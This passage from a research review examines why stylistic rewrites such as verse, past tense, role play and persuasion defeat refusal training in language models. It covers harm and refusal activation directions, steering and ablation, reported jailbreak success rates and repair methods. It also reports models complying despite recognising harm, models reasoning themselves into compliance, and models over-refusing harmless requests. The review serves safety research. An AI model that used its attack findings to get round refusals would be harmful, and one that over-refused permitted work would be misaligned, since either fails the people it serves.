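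The added style word may have given the model a competing task, since the model usually carried out the request in that style. The word may also have triggered an association with the style. Words suggesting professional, educational or fictional uses did not clearly reduce refusal, so an innocent-sounding word isn't enough to make the model comply.

Models can also learn to rely on sentence structure in a way that can override meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained OLMo-2 models from 2024 on facts from different subject areas, each with its own sentence pattern. The 7-billion-parameter model completed facts correctly 92% of the time in the usual pattern but 51% of the time in a pattern from another area. When they replaced key words with their opposites but kept the usual pattern, the model still gave the original answer 90% of the time.

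The results for refusal were less consistent. In OLMo-2-7B, sentence patterns from other tasks reduced refusal in some conditions and increased it in others. Contrary to what a simple explanation based on novelty would predict, an unfamiliar combination of form and content does not reliably produce compliance.

Existing studies don't clearly separate the effects of length and added tasks from the effect of style. Hadeliya and colleagues isolated length, using the easiest version of their tasks to limit failures of ability, but their padding was far longer than a poem. The literary rewrites from Galisai and colleagues change the style and add a task at the same time. Separating these effects requires an experiment that varies length, style and the added task one at a time.

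### Missing triggers and distribution shift

Removing trigger words can be a form of distribution shift. If nearly all the harmful requests in safety training contain alarming words, a request without them differs from those the model learned to refuse. Shaib and colleagues also treat learned shortcuts as a distribution-shift problem, in which models pick up easy cues that fail when the relationship between cue and meaning changes. If so, the missing-trigger explanation conflicts only with the narrower claim that refusal fails because the training data lack a particular style.

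The lexical account makes the distribution-shift explanation more useful by specifying which difference from the training data matters. Adding an irrelevant alarming word to the end of a harmful request presumably makes it less like an ordinary training request overall, yet the models that Zhang and colleagues tested refused such requests more often. If general unfamiliarity were the cause, they should have refused less often. A learned response to vocabulary explains the increase.

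Distance from the harmful training requests can't explain Kim and Kim's results either. Every training condition used the same harmful requests, so each harmless test request was equally far from them in every condition. Yet the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B answered the harmless requests differed by 32 points across conditions.

The harmless training examples also affect the outcome. When Xue and colleagues left them out, their model refused 96% of the most heavily reworded harmless requests, compared with 45% when they were included. A measure of distance therefore has to give more weight to the features the model learned to base refusal on if it is to predict which rewrites will defeat refusal, and those features depend on the whole training mixture.

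## Does the model still recognise the harm when it complies?

Editing a rewrite shows which words and features affect refusal, but not where inside the model refusal fails. The model might answer a harmful request written as a poem because its activations no longer mark the request as harmful. Or its activations might mark the harm as clearly as they do in prose, and the model answers anyway. In this debate, recognising harm means only that a model's activations differ reliably between harmful and harmless requests.

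If the harm signal disappears when a request is rewritten in another style, the model's recognition of harm has failed to generalize to that style. This would fit distribution shift and mismatched generalization, especially if recognition depends on trigger words. It would count against competing objectives as the main cause, because the objectives don't conflict if nothing marks the request as harmful.

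If the harm signal survives while refusal falls, the fault lies between recognition and action. Competing objectives predicts this, but mismatched generalization can too. Safety training may have taught the model to refuse requests it recognises as harmful only in the kinds of prompt the training covered, so the model could recognise harm in verse and still comply. Attention dilution also fits if the signal is present at the harmful words but too little of it reaches the point where the answer begins. Finding a surviving harm signal would therefore help more with locating the fault than with choosing between the explanations.

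### How researchers compute and test a direction

Researchers usually look for these signals as directions in the model's activations. They run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record the activation x at one layer and one token position. They then subtract one average from the other:

r = mean of x over harmful requests − mean of x over harmless requests.

Let r̂ be r scaled to length one. The dot product r̂ · x gives the strength of the signal for a new prompt.

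To test whether the direction affects behaviour, researchers change the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, and ablation removes whatever lies along it:

- steering: x′ = x + αr
- ablation: x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then r = (4, 0) and r̂ = (1, 0). Steering a harmless request at (1.5, 3) with α = 1 moves it to (5.5, 3), so its first number is now close to the harmful average. Ablating a harmful request at (4.5, 1) moves it to (0, 1). Neither step changes the second number. If steering makes the model refuse harmless requests and ablation stops it refusing harmful ones, the direction helps control refusal.

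Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models from 2023 and 2024. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute a candidate at every layer for each token between the request and the answer, then kept the candidate that worked best on other requests. Ablating it sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga.

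This result was ambiguous because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and accepted nearly all the harmless ones. A direction computed from the two sets could therefore represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two.

### From one direction to two

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, the model's activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that follow the request, they resembled those for other accepted requests. Researchers now commonly compute the harmfulness direction at the end of the request and the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2 (2023), the cosine between the two directions was about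 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

Steering harmless requests along either direction made the models refuse. To distinguish the two directions, Zhao and colleagues asked each model whether a request could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "No", which would normally signal a refusal, now meant that the request was harmless. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore affects how the model classifies a request, and the refusal direction mostly affects whether it refuses.

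On jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was low overall, but the harm signal stayed high for some kinds of attack. Persuasive rewordings were the attacks most similar to stylistic rewrites. A detector that read the harm signal in Qwen2, a model from 2024, caught 75% of the persuasive prompts, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, caught 17.8%. So the harm signal was often still detectable when the model complied.

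Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that they differed. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals due to lack of ability or an unclear request. But steering along the different directions had similar effects, raising refusal of harmful and harmless requests together.

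### How attacks change the two signals

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, two models from 2024. In Llama, the directions were most alike around layer 12 and diverged in the later layers, from about layer 20 to layer 28. Where they are nearly at right angles, a prompt can change one signal without changing the other. At layer 27, three types of successful attack left different patterns just before the answer:

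| Type of attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Active | Suppressed |
| Repeated rewording by another model | Suppressed | Active |
| Hiding the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Repeated rewording is the most similar to a stylistic rewrite, and the model seems not to recognise the harm in that case. That would count against competing objectives as the main cause. But none of the four explanations predicts the result that the refusal signal stays active while the model complies. This result also conflicts with the claim in the paper's own summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction before the answer begins.

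The harm signal might also be low because an attack that keeps rewording a request until the model answers may end up with a milder request. Chua and colleagues compared group averages, not each request with its own rewording, so a drop in how harmful the requests were could look like the model failing to recognise harm.

They also computed a pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the answers. By that measure, harmful answers obtained through personas or rewording resembled other harmful answers, even where the prompt had shown little harm signal. The model may detect harm in its own text that it missed in the request. However, text that openly describes something harmful is easier to recognise than a disguised request. They also measured each group's signal at the token where it peaked, which made them more likely to find one.

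A more controlled comparison comes from role play. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then put both into the same role-play setting. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one removes much of the effect of the role play itself. If r is this difference for plain requests and δ is the difference inside the role play, then

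retention = (δ · r) / (r · r).

A value of 1 means the contrast between harmful and harmless is as strong along its original direction as before, and 0 means none of it remains.

Chowdhury and colleagues calculated this for three models, using requests that the models refused when asked plainly:

| Outcome under role play | Retention at the request | Retention just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
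| Refusal disappears | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Refusal remains | not compared here | 0.26–0.30 |

The harm signal thus survived in the request but was mostly missing where the answer began. Role play weakened the signal at the start of the answer even when the model still refused. On average, the contrast fell by about 70% when models still refused and by about 90% when they stopped refusing.

Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing difference back just before the answer, which restored refusal in up to 100% of cases at selected settings. This shows that the difference can control whether the model refuses, but they tested the intervention on the same requests they had used to compute it. A related intervention, which reversed the effect of the role-play scenario, raised refusal of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so it did not restore a selective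 response to harm.

Role play also keeps the harmful request in its original words, so it is less surprising that the harm signal survives at those words than it would be if a poem had replaced them.

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) found a similar split between attention heads in two older Llama models. The study used 554 requests that the models refused when asked plainly but answered under attack. The attacks suppressed some early heads that normally contribute to refusal, while other heads in the middle layers responded more strongly than they did to the plain requests. Suppressing eight of the early heads raised attack success from 0% to over 95%. But the study scored every head against the refusal direction, so its "harmful features" may partly be a leftover refusal signal rather than recognition of harm.

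### Whether coupling the directions restores refusal

If refusal fails because recognised harm doesn't lead to it, training the two signals to occur together should help. Chua and colleagues tried this with the method that gives *HARC* its name, short for harmfulness-and-refusal coupling. Let p_harm be the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the end of the request, and p_ref the cosine between the refusal direction and the activation at the end of the prompt. For harmful requests, training reduces

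max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

which reaches zero only when both signals are at least m. For harmless requests, it penalizes positive values of either. The method applies similar penalties during the answer, trains the model on explicit refusals, and keeps its harmless answers close to those of the original model.

The comparison with ordinary refusal training on the same data is the most informative because it shows how much the extra steps add. The attack success rates below are averages over four kinds of attack. Over-refusal is how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful.

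| Model and measure | Original | Ordinary refusal training | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, attack success | 43.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, attack success | 63.2% | 25.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, over-refusal | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |

Ordinary refusal training achieved about four-fifths of HARC's reduction in attack success on Llama and three-quarters on Qwen. HARC's clearer advantage is that it reduced attack success without increasing over-refusal. With HARC, persuasive rewordings succeeded 1.0% of the time on Llama and 4.0% on Qwen, down from 65.5% and 72.8%.

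Requests hidden in code were the exception. Their success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% on Qwen. In both models, the harm signals for these prompts stayed close to those for harmless ones. Chua and colleagues explain that their training can amplify an existing signal but has little effect when a prompt produces almost none. If verse removes the harm signal in the same way, coupling would probably do little to stop models complying with harmful requests written in verse.

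These results don't establish that the original fault was a broken link between recognising harm and refusing. The formula adds the two penalties, so training can raise each signal separately, and better recognition could account for some of the improvement. To isolate the link, an experimenter would have to hold the harm signal fixed and strengthen only its effect on refusal.

### Refusal that disappears at the end of reasoning

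Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and refusal can also fail at that stage. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe to predict refusal from a model's activations, then applied it to each token of the reasoning. In several poorly protected models, the predicted chance of refusal rose and levelled off about as high as in well-protected ones, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the reasoning. Well-protected models showed little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

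The researchers traced the drop to a small group of attention heads. When they removed 3% of heads, attack success fell below 10%, and when they removed 10%, the probe's refusal score more than doubled. They didn't test the model's answers after the larger removal, because removing that many heads can make its text incoherent. They also acknowledge that one head can serve several purposes and that a model may compensate for a removed head, so removal is an imprecise test.

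Retraining supports the idea that these models were close to refusing. Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had attack success rates between 19.0% and 38.0% on two test sets. After training on the 700 examples with the largest drops from a set of about 40,000, their rates fell to between 3.0% and 6.0%.

This is good evidence that a model can begin to move toward refusal and then fail to refuse. It is weaker evidence that the model recognises the harm, because the probe predicts refusal, and Yin, Leong and colleagues infer recognition from its high score. They tested direct requests and adversarial prompts, not literary rewrites.

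Reasoning also makes steering harder to interpret. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, took 100 harmful requests that one of the DeepSeek-R1 distillations refused and steered the model away from refusal:

| Written reasoning | Steering during the answer | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning kept | Yes | 39% |
| No reasoning | Yes | 70% |
| New reasoning written under steering | Yes | 94% |
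| Reasoning from the steered run | No | 48% |

The original reasoning helped preserve refusal, and the reasoning written under steering accounted for some of the compliance. A researcher who steers a reasoning model but keeps its original reasoning could therefore wrongly conclude that the direction has little effect. Yang and colleagues tested only this model, so the percentages may not hold for others.

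### Signals that researchers can read but the model may not use

A probe can find information in a model's activations that has no effect on what the model does. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) shows this with questions about invented places and people. Gemma 2 2B (2024) often made up answers, even though its activations perfectly separated invented names from real ones. Steering along a direction computed from that separation made it fabricate more. The direction that produced refusals had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with another direction that detected invented names.

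That low cosine does not explain why the signal failed to control behaviour, because Galeone and colleagues found near-chance cosines for both steerable and unsteerable behaviours. The cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2 is therefore weak evidence that harm and refusal work separately, and the reversed-answer test is much stronger evidence.

The same problem occurs with harm. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) used harmful and harmless prompts matched for wording and structure. In Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention, a probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99% of the time, compared with 54% for a probe given only surface features, so the first probe was clearly detecting content. But amplifying its direction did not control refusal, while amplifying the difference between the harmful and harmless averages did. Kwon likewise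 found that, for a different kind of attack, adding the harm direction back did not selectively restore refusal.

Findings about one attack may not apply to another. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, from 2024, trained probes to predict which of 10,800 jailbreak attempts, made using 35 methods, had succeeded. The probes were accurate on methods in their training data but transferred poorly to other methods. So even if a probe explains success under role play, researchers would still have to test it on verse, and probably on changes of tense.

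### Tone and style on unchanged requests

Tone can move the refusal signal even when a request is harmless. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a first-person emotional statement before each of 512 requests from existing safety tests, leaving the requests unchanged. For harmless requests, this moved the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B toward refusal, and Llama's refusal rate rose from 17.19% to 21.35%. Harmful requests showed no consistent shift.

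*Say It Differently* found more unsafe answers when harmful requests sounded fearful, while Miao and colleagues found more refusals when harmless requests sounded emotional. These results complicate the idea that a user's distress simply makes the model more willing to help. Some of the refusals Miao and colleagues found may come from caution about the user's state, since the model in their example offers reassurance and ignores the task.

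The causal evidence is weaker than the evidence for the shift. Reversing the shift within a group of refusal-related features cut Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests by 2.60 percentage points, but reversing a random direction cut it by 1.82 points. Reversing the refusal direction alone had no effect. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) gives some independent support, because steering along emotion-related directions raised refusal in some cases and lowered it in others.

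Single style words have a clearer effect. Zhang and colleagues found that the words that lowered refusal also moved activations against a refusal-related direction. Across ten such words on harmful prompts, the size of that movement had a correlation of 0.65 with the effect on refusal. On harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse, the words cut refusal by 30 percentage points. Steering activations along the direction could both raise and lower refusal in all eight models, which shows that it has a causal effect. But they computed the direction by comparing alarming words with neutral ones and did not measure a separate harmfulness direction. A style word could therefore make the request seem less harmful to the model or weaken refusal directly.

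None of these studies measured both directions on the same harmful requests in prose and in a stylistic rewrite, and no other published study appears to have done so. These come closest:

| Study | Change to the prompt | Same requests before and after | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One added word | Yes | No | Yes |
| Miao and colleagues | Added emotional statement | Yes | No | Yes |
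| Chowdhury and colleagues | Role-play setting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chua and colleagues | Persona, rewording or code | No | Yes | Yes |

The attention-based probes on verse don't show whether the model still recognises the harm when it complies, because they measured where it attended and not whether its activations marked the request as harmful.

The result of the missing comparison could depend on where researchers read the harm signal. Chang and colleagues found that the request's last token explained the readings along the harmfulness direction in 71 of their 75 small models. A poem and its prose original rarely end with the same token, so the harm signal could appear to change only because the ending did. Giving both versions the same neutral ending would remove that difference, and averaging over the whole request, as Chowdhury and colleagues did, would at least reduce its effect.

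## Does training on restyled requests restore refusal, and how far does the repair spread?

If a model answers harmful requests in some style because its refusal data lack that style, training it to refuse harmful requests in that style should fix the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tried this with requests whose tense had been changed. The models they tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since changed how they train refusal, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. The reported success rates therefore don't describe current models, but the study's questions about cause are still open.

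### Past tense and future tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion put 100 harmful requests into the past tense, made 20 attempts at each, and counted a request as a success if any attempt drew an unsafe answer. On GPT-4o, 88% of the past-tense requests succeeded, compared with 1% of direct requests. Repetition accounts for part of the increase, but a single past-tense attempt succeeded 57% of the time. With a second judge model, the 20-attempt success rate was 65% instead of 88%.

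The future tense worked less well on every model, according to the main judge:

| Model | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 74% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 27% | 11% |

This asymmetry is hard to explain if refusal fails on a form simply because the form is rare in the refusal data. Most harmful requests in those data presumably use the present tense, so the past and future tenses should both be rare. Rarity can explain the asymmetry only if the future tense is less rare than the past. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that it may be, because safety data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events. Anyone with access to the data could check this by counting the harmful requests in each tense.

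They also suggest that models may treat questions about the past as more benign than questions about the future. That effect would come from meaning rather than rarity. A question about how people once did something is often a history question, so changing the tense can change what the user seems to want. They tested neither hypothesis.

The asymmetry varies in size between models. Changing requests from future to past tense multiplied the odds of success by about 21 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 2 for Gemma-2. The tenses mean the same thing to users of both models, so the difference presumably comes from how the developers trained them. That difference in training could still be either the number of future-tense refusals or a learned tolerance for historical questions.

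Transfer between languages is another problem for the rarity explanation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that refusal training in English often carries over to other languages, although harmful requests in most of those languages are presumably rare in the refusal data too. They guess that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages but need distinct representations for different tenses. If so, whether refusal carries over to a new form depends more on how similarly the model represents it to the forms it was trained to refuse than on how often it appears in the data.

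The results from Chang and colleagues also limit how much rarity can explain, since models with identical training data had different weak points. When a model was pretrained again on the same data, the most successful of 91 attack templates stayed the same in only 27% of comparisons. Templates with similar success rates can easily swap places, but the top template stayed the same in 67% of comparisons when only the random seed of the safety training changed.

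Past-tense requests about hacking and fraud succeeded almost every time on most models, but those about harassment, disinformation and sexual content succeeded less often. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the latter contain more words that signal harm. Their explanation fits the evidence that particular words trigger refusal, since changing the tense leaves most of the vocabulary in place.

### Adding past-tense refusals

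To restore refusal, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense requests from 50 of the harmful behaviours, each followed by the same one-sentence refusal. They mixed in ordinary conversations and tested the model on the other 50 behaviours. They measured over-refusal on 100 borderline but harmless requests about the same topics as the harmful ones.

| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
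|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

With 50 test behaviours, the rates of 0% and 2% differ by a single behaviour. The 74% apparently comes from all 100 behaviours, because the other two judges gave the untrained model 47% and 73%, and 50 behaviours can't produce odd percentages. The drop is large enough that it would remain if the untrained model were scored on the same 50.

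Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that past-tense requests were out of distribution for the refusal data, and they classify the attack as mismatched generalization. But their design also gives some support to competing objectives. They kept the number of refusals at 394 and changed only the number of ordinary conversations, from about 19,300 in the 2% mix to about 7,500 in the 5% mix. Attack success was 24% with the 2% mix and 0% with the 5% mix. Both models saw the same past-tense refusals, so the difference can be explained by the balance between examples of helping and refusing, but not by coverage of the style.

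### Three readings of a successful repair

A successful repair is weak evidence about the original cause, because new refusal data can work in at least three ways. The model may learn to recognise harm in a form where it used to miss it, become more inclined to refuse in general, or learn to refuse the style itself, whether or not the request is harmful. All three reduce attack success in the trained style, so telling them apart also requires testing the model on harmless requests in that style and harmful requests in styles left out of training.

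| What the model learned | Harmless requests in the trained style | Harmful requests in held-out styles |
|---|---|---|
| To recognise harm in more forms | It answers them | It refuses more, if recognition spreads |
| To give refusal more weight | It refuses some, mainly borderline ones | It refuses more |
| To refuse the style | It refuses most of them | Little changes |

The tense study reports neither test. A model that refused every question about the past, even one about how medieval bakers made bread, would have scored perfectly against past-tense attacks. This worry is realistic because Claude v1.3 had learned to refuse harmless role play.

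The over-refusal figures give a clue to what the model learned. After training on the 5% mix, it refused 22% of the borderline requests, which matched the harmful ones in topic but not in tense. Learning to refuse the past tense can't easily explain those refusals, but a stronger general tendency to refuse can, and so can a habit of refusing those topics. The 2% mix cut attack success by 50 points and raised over-refusal by only 3, so better recognition of harmful requests, or refusal of the past tense, is more plausible there than with the 5% mix.

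Broad refusal can contribute to a low attack success rate, so an evaluator who measures only attack success can mistake it for an improvement. In experiments by Xue and colleagues, the harmless training examples were harmful requests with the harmful part removed. When they used looser rewordings of those examples instead, attack success on one test set fell from 8.0% to 4.2%, but refusals of ordinary harmless requests rose from 21% to 60%.

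Some researchers do test harmless requests that look like attacks. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), for example, includes them in its measure of over-refusal. Such requests could separate the three readings only if they closely matched the trained style.

### What refusal sentences teach

All 394 refusals in the tense study used the same sentence, which may have made the repair easier. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compared training models to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal to training them to answer with a fixed sentence unrelated to refusing. Both training sets also included harmless instructions. Within about 100 steps, the models reproduced either sentence almost perfectly, even for harmful requests they had never seen.

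Rapid success on new harmful requests is therefore not unique to refusal. Any feature that separates the requests that get the sentence from the rest is enough. Harm is one such feature, and in the tense study the past tense could have been another if the ordinary conversations contained few questions about the past.

Kim and Kim, who found that stock refusal sentences made Llama-3.1-8B refuse more harmless requests that sound harmful, also tried other variants of the training answers. These show that the refusal itself was only part of the problem:

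| Training answers to harmful requests | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|
| Explanation only | 71% |
| Explanation, then a refusal sentence | 60% |
| One of 15 differently worded refusals, then explanation | 55% |
| A fixed polite phrase, then explanation | 44% |
| A fixed refusal sentence, then explanation | 39% |

A polite opening that thanked the user for asking did nearly as much damage as a refusal. Repeating an opening seems to lead the model to sort requests by superficial cues, whatever the opening means. Kim and Kim also examined which words most influenced the first token of the answer to harmless requests. After training on explanations alone, these words were relevant to the meaning in over 97% of cases, compared with under 14% when the training included refusal sentences.

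They then tied the refusal sentence to single words, and about 51 examples were enough to make a word trigger refusals. In each version of the training data, only the roughly 51 answers to requests containing one chosen word began with the refusal sentence, and the other answers contained only explanations. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, compared with 88% to 90% when the sentence was tied to a different word.

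The effect was less specific for "money". The model answered 60% of harmless requests about money after training on explanations alone, and 36% after training that paired the refusal sentence with that word. But the rate also fell to 42% when training paired the sentence with any of the other four words, so most of the drop came from having refusal sentences in the data at all. Each rate is based on 50 requests, so the remaining six-point difference is three answers.

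A model that learns to give a fixed refusal in response to a word could presumably learn to do the same for a tense or a verse form, though Kim and Kim did not vary style. Their results also suggest that specific explanations reduce this risk. Llama answered 80% of the harmless requests when the explanations named the requested action and what was wrong with it, compared with 66% when they were generic. It also answered slightly more harmful requests, 4% to 5% instead of 2% to 3%.

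### Tests on held-out styles

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, trained Llama 3.1 models on harmful requests in plain prose and tested them on past-tense and persuasive versions. One set of models learned to give direct refusals. The other learned to reason about each request step by step, rate the safety of its own reasoning, and base the final answer on that rating. These are the attack success rates:

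| Test requests | 8B, direct refusal | 8B, reasoning | 70B, direct refusal | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasive | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |

Refusal of past-tense requests improved greatly without past-tense training examples. A lack of training examples in a style therefore can't fully explain why rewriting a request in that style defeats safety training, since what the model learns from plain requests also affects how far refusal spreads. Refusal didn't spread fully, though, particularly to persuasion.

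Wang and colleagues plotted the models' activations to find out what had changed. In the model trained on direct refusals, attack prompts overlapped with helpful requests. After training on reasoning, almost all of the attack prompts were separate from helpful requests and closer to plain harmful ones. This suggests better recognition of harm, but some of the separation could reflect the style, because the plots did not include harmless requests in the past tense. The usefulness tests covered coding, mathematics and tool use, so they wouldn't show whether the model refuses harmless history questions.

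They also argue that the models trained on direct refusals already had the knowledge needed to refuse. When they drew 64 answers per prompt and in effect kept the safest, attack success on the 8B model fell from 50% to 20% for past-tense rewrites and from 92% to 32% for persuasion. This shows that refusal was still possible, but not that it was likely in any one answer. If the draws are independent, a model that refuses a prompt only 5% of the time has about a 96% chance of refusing it at least once in 64 draws.

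Another approach is consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model answer the disguised request and then, for each token yₜ of its answer, compute

log π(yₜ | disguised request) − log π₀(yₜ | plain request).

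Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the original. Both also receive the answer so far as input. Training lowers the average difference, which reaches zero when the model responds to the disguised request as the original responds to the plain one. For a harmful request, that normally means refusing.

With 100 harmful requests as training data, the method kept attack success at 0% or 1% on 100 new ones. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model to find new wordings. These attackers succeeded on 97% of the new requests against undefended models and on about 1% or fewer against the defended ones. The repair spread beyond the wordings in the training data, but these results don't show how well it would work on verse or other literary styles.

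Their comparison method, which trained on stored refusals instead of the model's own fresh answers, shows that a low attack success rate can be misleading. With this method, gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, resisted the attacking model about as well as it did when trained on fresh answers. But it refused many more harmless requests, and its accuracy fell below 10% on each of three general tests of science, mathematics and instruction following. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) found a milder trade-off. Matching the model's outputs gave the better defence, while matching its activations had almost no effect on refusals of harmless requests.

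Training meant to spread refusal can also make models less safe, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues found when they trained three open models to copy o1-mini's refusals of jailbreak prompts in many languages (*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*).

### Training on written safety rules

Developers can also teach a model the rules behind its refusals. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI did this for its o-series reasoning models. A model first answers requests with the relevant safety rules in its prompt and refers to them in its reasoning. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model with access to the rules to score its answers.

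In principle, a rule about the content of a request should apply in any style. OpenAI reported that deliberative alignment generalized strongly to unfamiliar safety scenarios, but its announcement gives no figures for individual styles. The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, cautioned that the test jailbreaks had been designed for models without this training.

In an early independent test, the tense study found that past-tense rewrites succeeded on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% to o1-preview with 20 attempts per request, although the answers were often less specific than those of other models. In successful cases, the summary of the model's reasoning often included a warning that the request might be harmful, but the model answered because the question was historical. At least in those cases, the model had some recognition of the possible harm, but it may have given the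 harm too little weight or judged a historical answer acceptable under its rules.

OpenAI's separate input filters also blocked only 27% of past-tense requests, compared with 78% of present-tense ones. A filter that only classifies requests isn't also trying to help the user, so competing objectives can't easily explain its failures. Unfamiliar wording or a change in meaning could explain them, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion had no access to the filters and couldn't determine which did.

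Wang and colleagues saw the same gap between reasoning and answer in their own models. In one example, a model trained to rate the safety of its reasoning gave that reasoning the lowest possible score and then produced the harmful answer. Adding an instruction to base the answer on the score cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 11.0% to 4.5%. A repair may therefore have to make models more likely to refuse once they recognise harm, as well as better at recognising it.

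Reasoning does not guarantee that link. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, warn that reasoning can be a "rubber stamp" for a response the model has already chosen. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that after training on harmless mathematics or coding problems, models can reason themselves into complying with plainly harmful requests, for instance by assuming the user has a legitimate purpose.

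Training on rules also leaves older behaviour in place. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six smaller models on the safety reasoning of larger ones. When a trained model gave an unsafe answer, often more than half of eight new answers to the same prompt were safe. The unsafe answers were also closer to what the model would have produced before training. Choosing the answer with activations least like those of the original model reduced attack success by an average of 28% to 35% on three test sets, while choosing at random barely helped. This fits the view that training makes refusal more likely without removing the original tendency to comply.

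Combining attack techniques may reveal what remains of that tendency. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) found that using several together raised attack success on gpt-oss-20b from 14.3% to 71.4%.

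## Is a style risky because refusal data lack it or because helpful data are full of it?

Adding refusals in a style to the training data can restore refusal in that style, but researchers disagree about what made the style risky. Bisconti and colleagues explain the effect of verse with the rarity account, in which a style is risky because the refusal data lack it. In the style-association account, the risk comes from how often the style appears in harmless instructions. A model that has answered thousands of harmless requests for lists may have learned that requests for lists are safe to answer.

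If a style is risky because refusal data lack it, an auditor would check styles that developers forgot to include, such as theological disputation. If the risk comes from a style's association with helpful answers, the auditor would check the styles that ordinary users request every day.

### Refusals as a share of a style's examples

Both accounts can be right, because a model may respond to the share of a style's training examples that are refusals. That share can be low because the style has few refusals or because it has many helpful answers. The counts in this table are invented:

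| Form of request | Answered | Refused | Refusal share | Share after adding 90 answers and 10 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 90,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 10% |
| List | 9,900 | 100 | 1% | 1.1% |
| Legal document | 45 | 5 | 10% | 10% |
| Verse | 50 | 0 | 0% | 6.7% |

The number of helpful answers in a style can't determine its risk by itself, because plain questions would then be the riskiest style. Judging by the number of refusals alone would make legal documents look much riskier than lists, even though refusals make up a tenth of the legal examples and only a hundredth of the lists.

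The last column is a rough way to represent a model's default for styles it has seen little of, though real models don't keep such counts. Fifty poems are too few to move the model far from its usual behaviour, so lists now look riskier than verse. A style with no examples would get 10%, the same as plain questions. The rarity account therefore needs a different default, in which the model tends to answer requests in an unfamiliar style.

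### Removing the style from a request

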